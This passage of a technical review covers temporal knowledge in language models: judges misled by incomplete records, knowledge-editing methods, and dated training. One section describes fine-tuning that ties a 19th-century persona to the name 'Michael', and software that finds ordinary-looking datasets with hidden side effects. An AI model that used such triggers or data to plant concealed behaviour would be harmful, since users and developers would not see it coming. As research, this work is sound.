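Real records have gaps, so the researchers removed half of the replacements from the record. It then listed 24 replaced documents as still in force, although the judges could also see the newer documents. The next table shows how many of these 24 outdated answers each judge caught.

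| What the judge had besides the texts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 10 | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| "In force", labelled as an unverified note | 24 | 18 | 17 | 2 |
| "In force", with a warning about gaps | 23 | 22 | 17 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. They missed 77 cases with the plain "in force" record, and in 75 of those they made no comment on the answer. A second random choice of gaps gave similar results, though it shared half of its 24 replacements with the first.

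The third row is the most relevant to dated labels because "no replacement recorded" was true, yet the judges mostly took it as evidence that nothing had changed. An empty end date in a validity interval could mislead a judge in the same way. Adding the date of the last check might help, but the study did not test this.

When warned about gaps, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude caught most of what they had missed, but they also went back to objecting to decoys. GPT-5.5, for instance, objected to eight of the 48 decoys with the warning and to none without it, even though the record was right about every decoy. These judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record in each case.

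The researchers also gave the judges an option to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 gaps, and the other judges used it for at most three. Some of Gemini's missing answers were therefore due to the original reply format, which had no option for reporting a disagreement.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the information they are given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. On questions from FreshQA, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement was a random name or other term of the same type, and from 98% to 90% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points in either case. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed,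 the drop almost disappeared, which suggests judges were following their own knowledge.

Outdated references are probably closer to the plausible replacements than to the random ones, because they name someone who once held the office. Lee and colleagues also found that the drop was small for facts that change quickly, perhaps because judges have weaker beliefs about them, but a small drop is helpful only when the answer key is current.

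## Editing a new president into a model and losing the old one

Knowledge editing changes a model's answers more directly than training with a grader does. A developer chooses a prompt, such as "The president of the United States is", and a new answer, such as "Donald Trump". Software then calculates a change to selected weights that makes the model give that answer. This takes much less computation than retraining. After an edit from Biden to Trump, the model should still name Biden for 2023, but the standard methods do nothing to ensure this.

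### What an edit optimises

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known editing methods. ROME relies on the two parts of each layer in a language model. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's activations separately. Meng and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers are especially important for recalling a fact when they process the last token of the subject's name.

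ROME treats one matrix in such a block, W, as a memory. A list of numbers that identifies the subject (the key, k) goes in, and a list that encodes facts about the subject (the value, v) comes out. An edit from Biden to Trump would work like this:

1. The software runs the model on short random texts that end in "United States" and averages the activations to get k.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model continue the prompt with "Donald Trump".
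3. It changes W so that Wk = v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The second step minimises

loss(v) = −log P_v("Donald Trump" | prompt) + KL

Here P_v is the model's probability with v in place, averaged over random texts put before the prompt. The KL term measures how much the model's continuations of "United States is a" have changed, and is meant to preserve what the model has learned about the subject in general.

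Biden does not appear in this formula. The third step doesn't protect the old fact either, because it preserves the outputs for other keys, and both presidencies share the key for "United States". In a prompt such as "The president of the United States in 2023 was", the key cannot depend on the date, because the date comes after "United States" and these models process each token using only the tokens before it.

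In ROME's main test, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. After the edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer led by 97.9 percentage points on average, so the old answer's average probability was at most about 1%. That low probability would be fine for a question about the present, but the test has no questions about the past.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which builds on ROME. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once. Its loss also contains only the new answer. MEMIT defines a valid list of edits as one without two answers for the same subject and relation, so "Biden" and "Trump" can't both be the president unless the relation includes the date.

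Some newer methods also penalise the old answer. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, train models on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. When a fact about an existing person or thing changes, the dispreferred answers include the outdated one, along with invented answers and needless abstentions. Penalising the outdated answer treats an update like a correction, which is safe only if the question makes clear which period it is about.

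### A test with chains of dated facts

*History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to define and measure this problem. Its benchmark, ATOKE, consists of 8,820 chains of dated facts from the YAGO database, such as the succession of US presidents from Obama to Biden. The chains cover 13 relations, most commonly which team an athlete plays for.

Yin and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They started each chain at the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall, and added an invented successor at the end so that there would always be something new to insert. They then edited in the next fact and asked two kinds of question:

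- **Explicit questions** state the period, as in "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?"
- **Relative questions** use words such as "current" or "previous term".

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after one edit. METO is the remedy Yin and colleagues propose, and MEND uses a second network to calculate the change in weights.

| Method | New fact, explicit | New fact, explicit and reworded | New fact, relative | Earlier fact, explicit | Earlier fact, relative |
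|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 97.0 | 81.6 | 2.41 | 1.6 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 93.8 | 78.9 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 92.2 | 75.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.4 | 85.3 | 74.1 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| MEND | 80.5 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| MEND with METO | 83.3 | 33.5 | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.2 |

With ROME alone, the model gave the new answer almost every time but the earlier one in only 2.41% of cases. The edit prompts included dates, which the original methods don't require, so missing dates can't explain why the model forgot the earlier answer. Putting a date in the prompt isn't enough to preserve the earlier answer if the loss function rewards only the new one.

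Relative questions were usually harder. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to work out the order of events to answer them. For the new fact, the explicit question had the same wording as the edit prompt, so the reworded version is a fairer comparison. With ROME, that comparison gives a gap of 15 points (97.0% against 81.6%). For the earlier fact, scores of 1% to 2% are too low to compare.

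Repeated edits did more damage. After Yin and colleagues had edited in every fact of a chain in turn, ROME scored 0.26% and MEMIT scored 0.27% on all the earlier facts, including answers that previous edits had inserted successfully. ROME scored 99.9% on extending the term of someone already in office, but that edit doesn't change the answer.

### Editing the old fact along with the new one

METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective) can be added to any of these methods. It works in three steps:

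1. It asks the model for the fact it currently holds, such as Trump's presidency.
2. It edits in both this fact and the new one, each with its dates.
3. It makes further edits that train the dates themselves. For instance, "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" should lead to "2017 to 2021".

METO doesn't edit in any president earlier than the one being replaced. Yin and colleagues assume that the model already treats those earlier presidents as past and that only the latest one it knows needs an end date.

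With METO, MEMIT's score on the earlier fact rose from 2% to 30%, but its score on the new fact fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. Its score on reworded questions fell by only seven points, so about half of the drop is specific to the exact wording of the edit prompt. ROME kept almost all of its score on the new fact but reached only 20% on the earlier one. After repeated edits, ROME scored 16% on earlier facts and MEMIT scored 22%.

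Yin and colleagues don't report how often a model got both answers right for the same office. For MEMIT with METO, the share must be between 16.7% (86.4 + 30.3 − 100) and 30.3%, so the edited model still got at least one of the two answers wrong for most offices.

There is also no score for the unedited GPT-J. GPT-J had recalled the first fact in every chain, so a fall to 2% almost certainly means a large loss. But recalling that Obama is president is easier than answering a question about 2009 to 2017, and GPT-J may have failed many of the dated questions before any edit. This makes METO's 30% hard to judge, since METO would have preserved a third of the model's accuracy if the unedited score was 90%, but nearly all of it if the score was 35%. METO also writes the old fact into the model again, so some of the 30% may be newly inserted knowledge.

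### Where the date enters the computation

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) investigated why edits spread to other dates. They used causal tracing, a method related to activation patching that Meng and colleagues developed for ROME. They added random noise to either the subject or the date in dated questions that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, which makes the correct answer less probable. They then restored one activation at a time from the run without noise and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

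Restoring the feed-forward block in layer 4 at the last token of the subject's name gave the largest recovery when the noise was on the subject, but did almost nothing when the noise was on the date. The activations at that token were also nearly identical for an old and a new date, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in layers 4 to 8 (1 means they point in the same direction).

At the end of the prompt, the similarity between the activations for the two dates rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and then fell to about 0.70. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model first looks up the subject without regard to the date, then uses the date in later layers to choose the answer.

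The evidence that the model picks up the date early is stronger than the evidence that it applies the date late. Huang and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of facts with both dated answers right from 74% to 23%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15, where tracing had found the strongest flow of date information, made no difference. The model therefore has to pick up the date early. The claim that it applies the date late is inferred mainly from the similarity scores, which don't show what makes the activations differ.

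The finding about the subject explains why an edit has trouble separating dates. If ΔW is the change to the matrix, then

‖ΔW k₂₀₂₆ − ΔW k₂₀₂₃‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖k₂₀₂₆ − k₂₀₂₃‖

The keys for the two years are almost the same, so the edit adds almost the same value to both. Huang and colleagues therefore don't try to store a separate value for each year. PRISM Edit searches for a single value that later layers can turn into either answer, depending on the date in the prompt. Its loss is

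loss = L_new + 2 L_old + 2 L_undated + penalties

Each L is the negative log-probability of the right answer to one question. The right answer is Trump for 2026, Biden for 2023, and Trump when the question has no date. The penalties limit side effects. Unlike ROME's loss, this one includes a separate term for the old answer.

### Results on newer models

To test this, Huang and colleagues collected 22,708 changes from Wikidata in which the new holder started after the beginning of 2023. In one, Olivia Chow replaces John Tory as head of government of Toronto. They edited 1,000 of these changes into each model, in batches of 100. The largest group concerns people's employers, and only 78 concern heads of state or government. The models had to write the correct name.

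AlphaEdit, the strongest rival, is a version of MEMIT that restricts weight changes to protect other facts. Huang and colleagues gave both methods the old and new facts as two separate edits, so MEMIT received more information here than in Yin and colleagues' first test. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | New answer, dated | Old answer, dated | Both right | New answer, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
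| Llama-3-8B | Unedited | 9.5 | 15.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 13.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 19.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 37.4 | 61.7 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 5.1 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 51.2 | 52.6 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-J | METO | 48.7 | 52.4 | 28.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 96.8 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 48.0 |
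| GPT-J | PRISM Edit | 99.1 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 91.2 |

On Qwen3-4B, the newest of the four models tested, PRISM Edit got both answers right in 41% of cases and AlphaEdit in 19%.

Llama-3 gave only 15.7% of the old answers before any edit, so PRISM Edit must have inserted most of the 60.8% that the model gave afterward. The test shows that an edit can write two dated answers into a model together. It is much weaker evidence about whether an edit preserves answers the model could already give, because the researchers didn't score those answers separately.

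PRISM Edit's clearest advantage is on questions without a date, which have their own term in the loss. In a smaller test on 100 facts, removing that term cut the share of undated questions that got the new answer from 74% to 39%. A model that has learned the old and new answers with their dates doesn't automatically give the current one when the date is missing.

AlphaEdit's 95.3% on GPT-J counts against the claim that separate edits for different dates must fail. The limit in the formula applies to the value the edited layer produces, not to the final answer. Two edits with nearly the same key may blend into one value, which later layers then process differently for each date, much as PRISM Edit is designed to work. This doesn't happen reliably, since on GPT-2 XL AlphaEdit gave 90.0% of the new answers but only 7.4% of the old ones.

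ROME scored 0% on everything in Llama-3, including the new facts, and this failure has little to do with time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that in a long series of edits, ROME's edits succeed fully only until the model breaks down.

GRACE, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, did better on the original wording of the questions. It stores edits in an external table and looks them up when a prompt matches. With it, Llama-3 got both dated answers right in 93.5% of cases. When Huang and colleagues reworded the questions, the scores fell to 7.5% for new answers and 13.9% for old ones, the same as the unedited model's.

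PRISM Edit still failed on most of the facts in Llama-3. The researchers sampled 26 failed edits from another dataset and put each value directly into the model's activations. This worked for 25 of them, so the main problem seems to be writing the value into the weights alongside 99 others.

Huang and colleagues also tested only one old and one new answer per fact, with dates given as years. An edit that covers Biden and Trump does not cover Obama. Many facts change more than once. In a timeline in *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026), the title of world's richest person changes hands six times between January 2024 and September 2025. Larry Ellison holds it for a single day, and Elon Musk holds it in three separate periods.

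### Whether the old fact is destroyed or outcompeted

A model that no longer names Biden as president in 2023 after an edit may have lost the fact, or it may still contain it but give the new answer a higher probability. Similarly, an unedited model can rank an older name above a newer one it has learned.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, showed that an edited model can return to its old answer. After an edit from Biden to Trump, Llama-3-8B completed "The President of the United States is" with the new name. When they added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before that prompt, the model answered Biden again. Across three kinds of added text, models edited with ROME or MEMIT gave the old answer in 37% to 62% of cases.

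These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases where an edit had already failed this way. The added text also contains the old name, so the model could copy it. But Xie and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention in later layers, which ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because its prompts don't supply the old answer. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, ordered by size. A ROME edit adds one such component, which is usually among the largest. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the largest components from the edited matrix, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. The model's original output returned for up to 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3, and 63% in Qwen2.5.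 With nothing removed, it returned for at most 1%.

They made one edit at a time and compared only the first token of the answer, and their main dataset consists of invented facts without dates. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later undid chosen edits and largely kept the rest, provided that the model contained only a moderate number of edits. But undoing an edit replaces the new answer with the old one, so it doesn't produce a model that can give both.

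Huang and colleagues replaced Llama-3's activations for the subject with a value optimised only for the new answer, leaving the weights unchanged. The success rate on questions about the earlier period fell from 92% to 2%, even though the old fact can't have been erased from the weights.

Repeated edits are different, as ROME's own formula shows. Let W₀ be the original matrix and u a list of numbers that depends only on the key, scaled so that uᵀk = 1. The first edit inserts the value v₁ and the second replaces it with v₂:

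W₁ = W₀ + (v₁ − W₀k)uᵀ

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂ − W₁k)uᵀ = W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k)uᵀ

The second line follows because W₁k = v₁, so v₁ cancels out. In this idealised case, if a developer edits Trump and then Biden into a model whose only stored president is Obama, the edit for Trump leaves no trace in the final matrix, unless v₂ happens to preserve part of it. The final matrix still includes the original matrix W₀, which helped produce "Obama", but the second edit outweighs its contribution. In practice, the keys for the two edits may differ slightly, so v₁ would not cancel out completely.

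A test on dated questions could separate these cases:

1. Ask the unedited model dated questions in several wordings, and keep the facts it knows.
2. Edit in only the new fact and ask again, to measure how many old answers disappear.
3. For each missing answer, block the new name, as Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", and check whether the old name comes next.
4. Remove the edit's component from the matrix and ask once more.
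5. Repeat the third and fourth steps with facts that the model never knew, to find out how often it guesses the right name.

If blocking the new name makes the edited model produce the old one far more often than guessing would, the model can still retrieve the old fact, but the new one outcompetes it. If the old name comes back only when the edit is removed, the old fact is still in the weights, but the edit prevents the model from retrieving it. If neither brings the old name back, the fact is probably gone.

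## Training methods that tie an answer to its date

John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) lists a "Swallow-tailed Hawk", which birdwatchers now call the swallow-tailed kite. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names from Audubon's book, each given as the answer to a request for a bird species. The model also began to answer questions unrelated to birds as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

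The bird names used as training labels were correct in 1838 and are outdated now, but nothing in the examples gave the year. A model can fit such examples by learning some unusual bird names. It can also fit them by shifting the date it treats as the present, which would change its answers on every subject.

Such a shift is plausible because a model learns which year is the present from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it uses. Across 13 models, this estimate was on average less than a year from the training cutoff. Their answers to a direct question about the current year came to match the estimate only during fine-tuning, which suggests a fairly small set of examples can change those answers.

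Clarke and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They put the name "Michael" in front of every request whose answer was an obsolete bird name. In some runs they added requests from "James" or "Alice", whose answers were names from the same book that are still in use. They then asked each model ten general questions, and another model judged whether the replies showed a 19th-century persona.

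With 600 obsolete names and nothing else, Qwen showed the persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 current names raised this to 71.9%, and Gemma reached 77.3%. The rate stayed low when the question came from anyone else. Several controls narrow down the cause:

- With 5,000 examples that were all obsolete or all current, the rate was at most 4.9%.
- With the same total number of examples and training steps but only 100 obsolete names, Gemma reached just 7.7%. The current names and the longer training therefore don't produce the persona by themselves.
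- General instruction data in place of the current bird names had no effect. Modern names for the same species as the obsolete ones had the strongest effect.

The judge was lenient, so the exact rates are uncertain, but leniency can't explain a difference of more than 60 points.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. If every training example comes from Michael, the name doesn't help to predict the answer, and training attributes the old style to the task of naming birds. Once James and Alice get modern answers to the same requests, the name is what separates the two groups. The share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name is

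L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of obsolete examples, n_c is the number of current ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds of request are, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to attribute the trait to the task (a) and to the name (c). With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 600 obsolete names and q = 1, L is 0.03 without current names and 0.28 with 20,000 of them. The increase is in the right direction, but 0.28 is well below the measured 72%.

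A date could serve the same purpose as the name. If the training examples labeled old answers "As of 1838" and new ones "As of 2025", a model could learn to give the old answers only for the old date. Clarke and colleagues didn't test dates, but their results suggest a date helps most when training examples include different answers for different dates.

Developers can't count on noticing such side effects by reading the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built software that searches for ordinary-looking datasets with unexpected effects, and found 6,575 of them. Machine-learning researchers who were shown some of these datasets predicted an effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model did so in 86%. The search favoured datasets with effects that are hard to predict, so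 people may do better on ordinary data.

### Putting the year in front of the text

The most direct remedy is to include the date in the training text. An ordinary model learns P(answer | question). Dhingra and colleagues trained one to learn P(answer | question, date) by changing only the input:

1. They collected a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018.
2. They removed a name or a date from each sentence.
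3. They put the year of publication in front, for example "year: 2014".
4. They trained the model to fill the gap, with the same objective as before.

Here are some of the gaps that the dated model filled correctly and the undated one did not:

| Statement | Year | Undated model | Dated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ___ is the chair of the Federal Reserve | 2019 | Janet Yellen | Jerome Powell |
| ___ is the head of the government of the United Kingdom | 2011 | Theresa May | David Cameron |
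| Marissa Mayer works for ___ | 2011 | Yahoo | Google |

Yellen is an outdated answer. The other two wrong answers are anachronistic, because May became prime minister in 2016 and Mayer joined Yahoo in 2012. Averaging over a long period would produce errors in both directions.

But the comparison favors the dated model a little, because the undated model apparently received no year in the main test either. Nothing in its input showed that the question about the prime minister was about 2011. The dated model's small overall advantage therefore reflects both training with dates and having the year in the question. It's surprising that the advantage wasn't larger, though it did grow with model size. Over 2010 to 2020, dates made almost no difference to a model with 110 million weights (20.5 against 20.7) but added about two points with 11 billion (30.5 against 28.4).

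The dates were more useful when the researchers updated the models with articles from 2019. The undated model improved on 2019 but got worse on the years before. The dated model got only slightly worse on those years, as long as no more than 60% of the new training examples came from 2019. With an even mix of old and new articles, it took 10,000 extra training steps to match a dated model retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The prefix lets a developer add a new fact without training against the old one, though the old articles in the mix also contributed to these results.

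Adding a prefix takes almost no extra computation, but it requires a date for every document, and the publication date only roughly indicates when a statement holds. For example, a 2018 article about Obama's first term gets the prefix "year: 2018". Only about 3.9% of the sentences mention a year from the period, so the prefix is usually the only date available. Training text that covers a longer period also gives the model more facts to store. When Dhingra and colleagues extended the text back to 2004, the dated model's advantage shrank.

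### Setting a model to one year

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) took almost the opposite approach. They left dates out of the questions and fine-tuned a model to answer all of them as of one chosen year.

The researchers first built a set of 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama-2-70B has a training cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. To shift its answers to 2022, the researchers sampled ten answers from the model to each training question, kept the 5,000 questions where the samples came closest to the right answer for 2022, and fine-tuned the model on those questions and answers. They selected questions this way because they wanted the model to use facts it had already learned, not to learn new ones.

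The paper scores answers with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. On new questions, the score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.9, a 62% improvement but still a low score. The method can also target an earlier year. Fine-tuning to 2010 made the model up to 2.8 times as good at questions about that year.

Zhao and colleagues ran two further experiments as controls. Training on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model to a recent year. When they trained on Natural Questions, a 2019 dataset of search questions, the model's answers moved towards 2017. They suspect this is because much of the dataset's information comes from around that time.

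The second control is some of the best evidence that outdated answers in a training set can affect a model's answers to other questions. Natural Questions was not designed to set a model to any year, and only about a tenth of its questions have answers that depend on the date. Yet training on it seems to have made the model's answers to other questions older. The shift is modest, though, and Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation, for instance by training on the same questions with updated answers.

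A model fine-tuned to one year goes out of date, so a model set to 2022 needs another round of training in 2023. It also does worse on neighbouring years than a model trained for them. On answers for 2021, the model set to 2022 scored 23.7, while the one set to 2021 scored 29.2.

A variant deals with facts that a model knows only up to an earlier year. For each question, the researchers looked for the latest year for which the model could give the right answer. They then trained it to state that year before answering, beginning with the words "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year". The score for 2022 was lower, at 25.7, but the answers were right for some year more often than with the other methods. If the stated year is right, the dated answer is also much more useful to the reader than an undated one.

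### One fact in three training sets

The chair of the Federal Reserve shows how much the form of the training data matters. Ben Bernanke held the post until January 2014, Yellen from February 2014 to February 2018, and Powell after that. Suppose a developer in 2019 writes one of three training sets:

- **Undated, newest answer only.** "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" Powell.
- **Dated, newest answer only.** "As of 2019, who chairs the Federal Reserve?" Powell.
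- **Dated, full history.** The same question as of 2013 (Bernanke), 2016 (Yellen) and 2019 (Powell).

The table shows which questions each set prepares a model for.

| Question | Undated, newest only | Dated, newest only | Dated, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date, asked in 2019 | Yes | Probably | Only if the model takes 2019 as the present |
| As of 2019 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| As of 2016 | No, and it may favour Powell | No, and it may favour Powell | Yes |
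| As of 2013 | No, and it may favour Powell | No, and it may favour Powell | Yes |
| No date, asked after the next handover | No, the label is now outdated | No, but the label is still true | No, but the labels are still true |

The first set is a small version of what Zhao and colleagues used. The second includes a date, but the date is the same in every example, so a model can ignore it and still get every training answer right. Similarly, training did little to make Clarke's models connect the old bird names with Michael, because every request came from him. The prompts for Yin and colleagues' edits to GPT-J also included dates, but the model still lost almost all the earlier answers.

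The third set encourages the model to use the date, because the three questions differ only in their dates. But the tests of PRISM Edit showed that dated examples alone don't determine how a model answers undated questions. A developer should therefore also add undated questions, and record when their answers need replacing.

The table is a prediction, because none of these experiments trained one model on each of the three sets. It is also unclear how far the benefit would extend to offices outside the training set. Zhao and colleagues found that a preferred year carries over to new questions, so the habit of using a date might carry over too. The facts would not, so a model that learns to pay attention to "As of 2016" still needs to have read who led the Bank of Japan that year.

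### Separate models for separate periods

If mixing periods in one model causes averaging, a developer can keep them apart. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, called experts, on web pages collected in 2013–2014, 2015–2016 and so on up to 2023–2024. When a question comes with a date, the system leaves out the experts from later periods and combines the others:

P(next token | text) = Σₖ wₖ × Pₖ(next token | text)

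The sum is over the remaining experts, whose weights wₖ add up to 1. The simplest version gives every expert the same weight. In two other versions, a small network called a router learns the weights from the text.

Leaving out later experts prevents anachronistic answers but not outdated ones. The invented numbers below are for a question about who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019.

| Expert | Yellen | Powell |
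|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2017–2018 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2019–2020 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Equal weights | 0.525 | 0.325 |

With equal weights, the system outputs Yellen, because three of the four experts were trained on text published wholly or partly before the handover. If the newest expert had a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, Powell would score 0.64 and Yellen 0.27. The router therefore has to learn when to give newer experts more weight. For a question about the boiling point of water, the older experts are just as useful.

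To test the system, the researchers wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were once right, became right later, or were never right. The paper's summary reports up to 15% fewer errors that use future knowledge, but its conclusion gives roughly the same figure for all answers from the wrong time, and the detailed results emphasise a drop in outdated and irrelevant answers. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from the main idea of leaving out later experts.

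On eight tests unrelated to dates, the best version averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text at once. Each expert was trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens, while the single model was trained on 100 billion. However, the developer can cover 2025–2026 by training one more expert without changing the existing ones, which preserves the older knowledge.

Like the prefixes, the periods depend on accurate dates. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by when software collected them, not when somebody wrote them, so a page from 2014 that was still online in 2023 can end up in the newest group. Sorting this way keeps later text out of the earlier experts but lets outdated text into the later ones.

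Other developers use date-limited models without combining them. Economists, for example, want to test whether a model could have predicted a market movement, and the test is invalid if the model's training data includes what happened. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and took about 2,000 hours to train on an A100 graphics processor. Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge if a modern model writes the example questions, so the developers required these examples to use almost only words from the dated source document.

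*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar series that begins with a 1999 cutoff, and acknowledges that limiting the training text lowers performance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trains models on much older material, Polish texts from before 1918, and mentions TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. The dates of old printed works come from catalogues, and somebody has to check them.

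Training a model only on text from before a strict cutoff date prevents it from giving answers that come from after that date, if the texts are dated correctly. Like other models, it can still blend answers from different years within the period it covers. For example, English text from before 1913 refers to several monarchs and many prime ministers.

### Predicting when an answer will expire

The methods so far change the model that answers. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) keep that model unchanged and train a second, smaller one to estimate how long a fact stays true. They turn the question and its answer into a statement and add a blank for the duration, as in "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens, lasting ___", where the correct duration is four years. The smaller model assigns probabilities to 13 durations, from seconds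 to centuries. It learns from facts with known start dates in Wikidata and from news sentences that mention a duration.

The system then reduces its confidence in the answer:

new confidence = old confidence × P(duration ≥ time since training)

Suppose a model is 60% confident in an answer, the question comes three years after training, and the fact has a 30% chance of lasting at least three years. The confidence adjusted for the delay is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the system can look the answer up or abstain.

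Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions from *SituatedQA*, using systems trained on answers from 2018. By 2021, the answers to 157 of them had changed. One system, T5, got 36.0% right when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% against the 2021 answers, but its confidence stayed the same. The discount halved the gap between its confidence and accuracy, from 0.265 to 0.131. For a second system, which retrieved passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the gap fell from 0.433 to 0.235.

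Much of this gain comes from lowering confidence in general rather than from knowing which facts change. When the researchers lowered every answer's confidence by the same amount, matched to the average discount, the gaps fell to 0.180 and 0.259, which accounts for about 63% of the improvement in the first system and 88% in the second. The discount also did not make T5 better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The duration estimates were off by more than eight years on average, although well over half were within three years.

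The estimates can also help decide when to search. T5 alone scored 17.4%, and a system that always searched an updated Wikipedia scored 19.6%. A system that searched only when the fact was at least 50% likely to have changed scored 20.5%, with fewer than half as many searches. The reduction in searches is the clearer benefit, since the 0.9-point gain over always searching comes from about three of the 322 questions.

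Without such estimates, GPT-4, as tested in 2023, declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not.

The formula does not account for when a fact began. Suppose a model finished training in 2016, names Yellen as Federal Reserve chair in 2019, and the predicted duration is four years. Only three years have passed since training, so a simple cut-off leaves the confidence unchanged. But Yellen took office in 2014, so the predicted four years ended in 2018. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this problem, which a label with a start date would solve.

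### Rewards for answers that fit the date

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use dates, if the grader's answers are correct for the date of each question. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* describes LegalSearch-R1, a legal search agent trained this way. It is based on Qwen2.5-7B and can search the web, read web pages, and look up every historical version of 16 Chinese statutes. The developers stored each provision with its validity interval, which they call a validity window, and the lookup tool filters by date, as in the German study.

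One of its cases concerns a couple who left three conflicting wills: a handwritten one from 2001, a notarised one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004, the year both died. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, neither of the other wills could override the notarised one. Under the Civil Code, in force since 2021, the most recent will prevails. The answer key contains "notarised will", so an agent that applies today's law gets no credit.

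The reward for a complete attempt is very simple:

- 0 if the output breaks the required format
- otherwise, 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't

For some tasks, "matches" has a special definition. When the agent recites an article of law, for example, its text must score at least 0.95 for overlap with the original. The reward has no separate term for the date, which affects it only because the answer key holds the answer for the year of the case.

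The agent trained on 3,584 questions, making eight attempts at each. Of these questions, 2,104 mention a year. The table compares the agent with the untrained base model and with the best result among the other systems, which include much larger models and legal specialists.

| Task | Base model | Best other system | LegalSearch-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting an article as of a date | 36.4 | 63.3 | 96.7 |
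| Finding the article that applies | 68.8 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Predicting the criminal charge | 40.6 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| Legal knowledge | 35.9 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| Case analysis | 31.3 | 54.7 | 46.1 |
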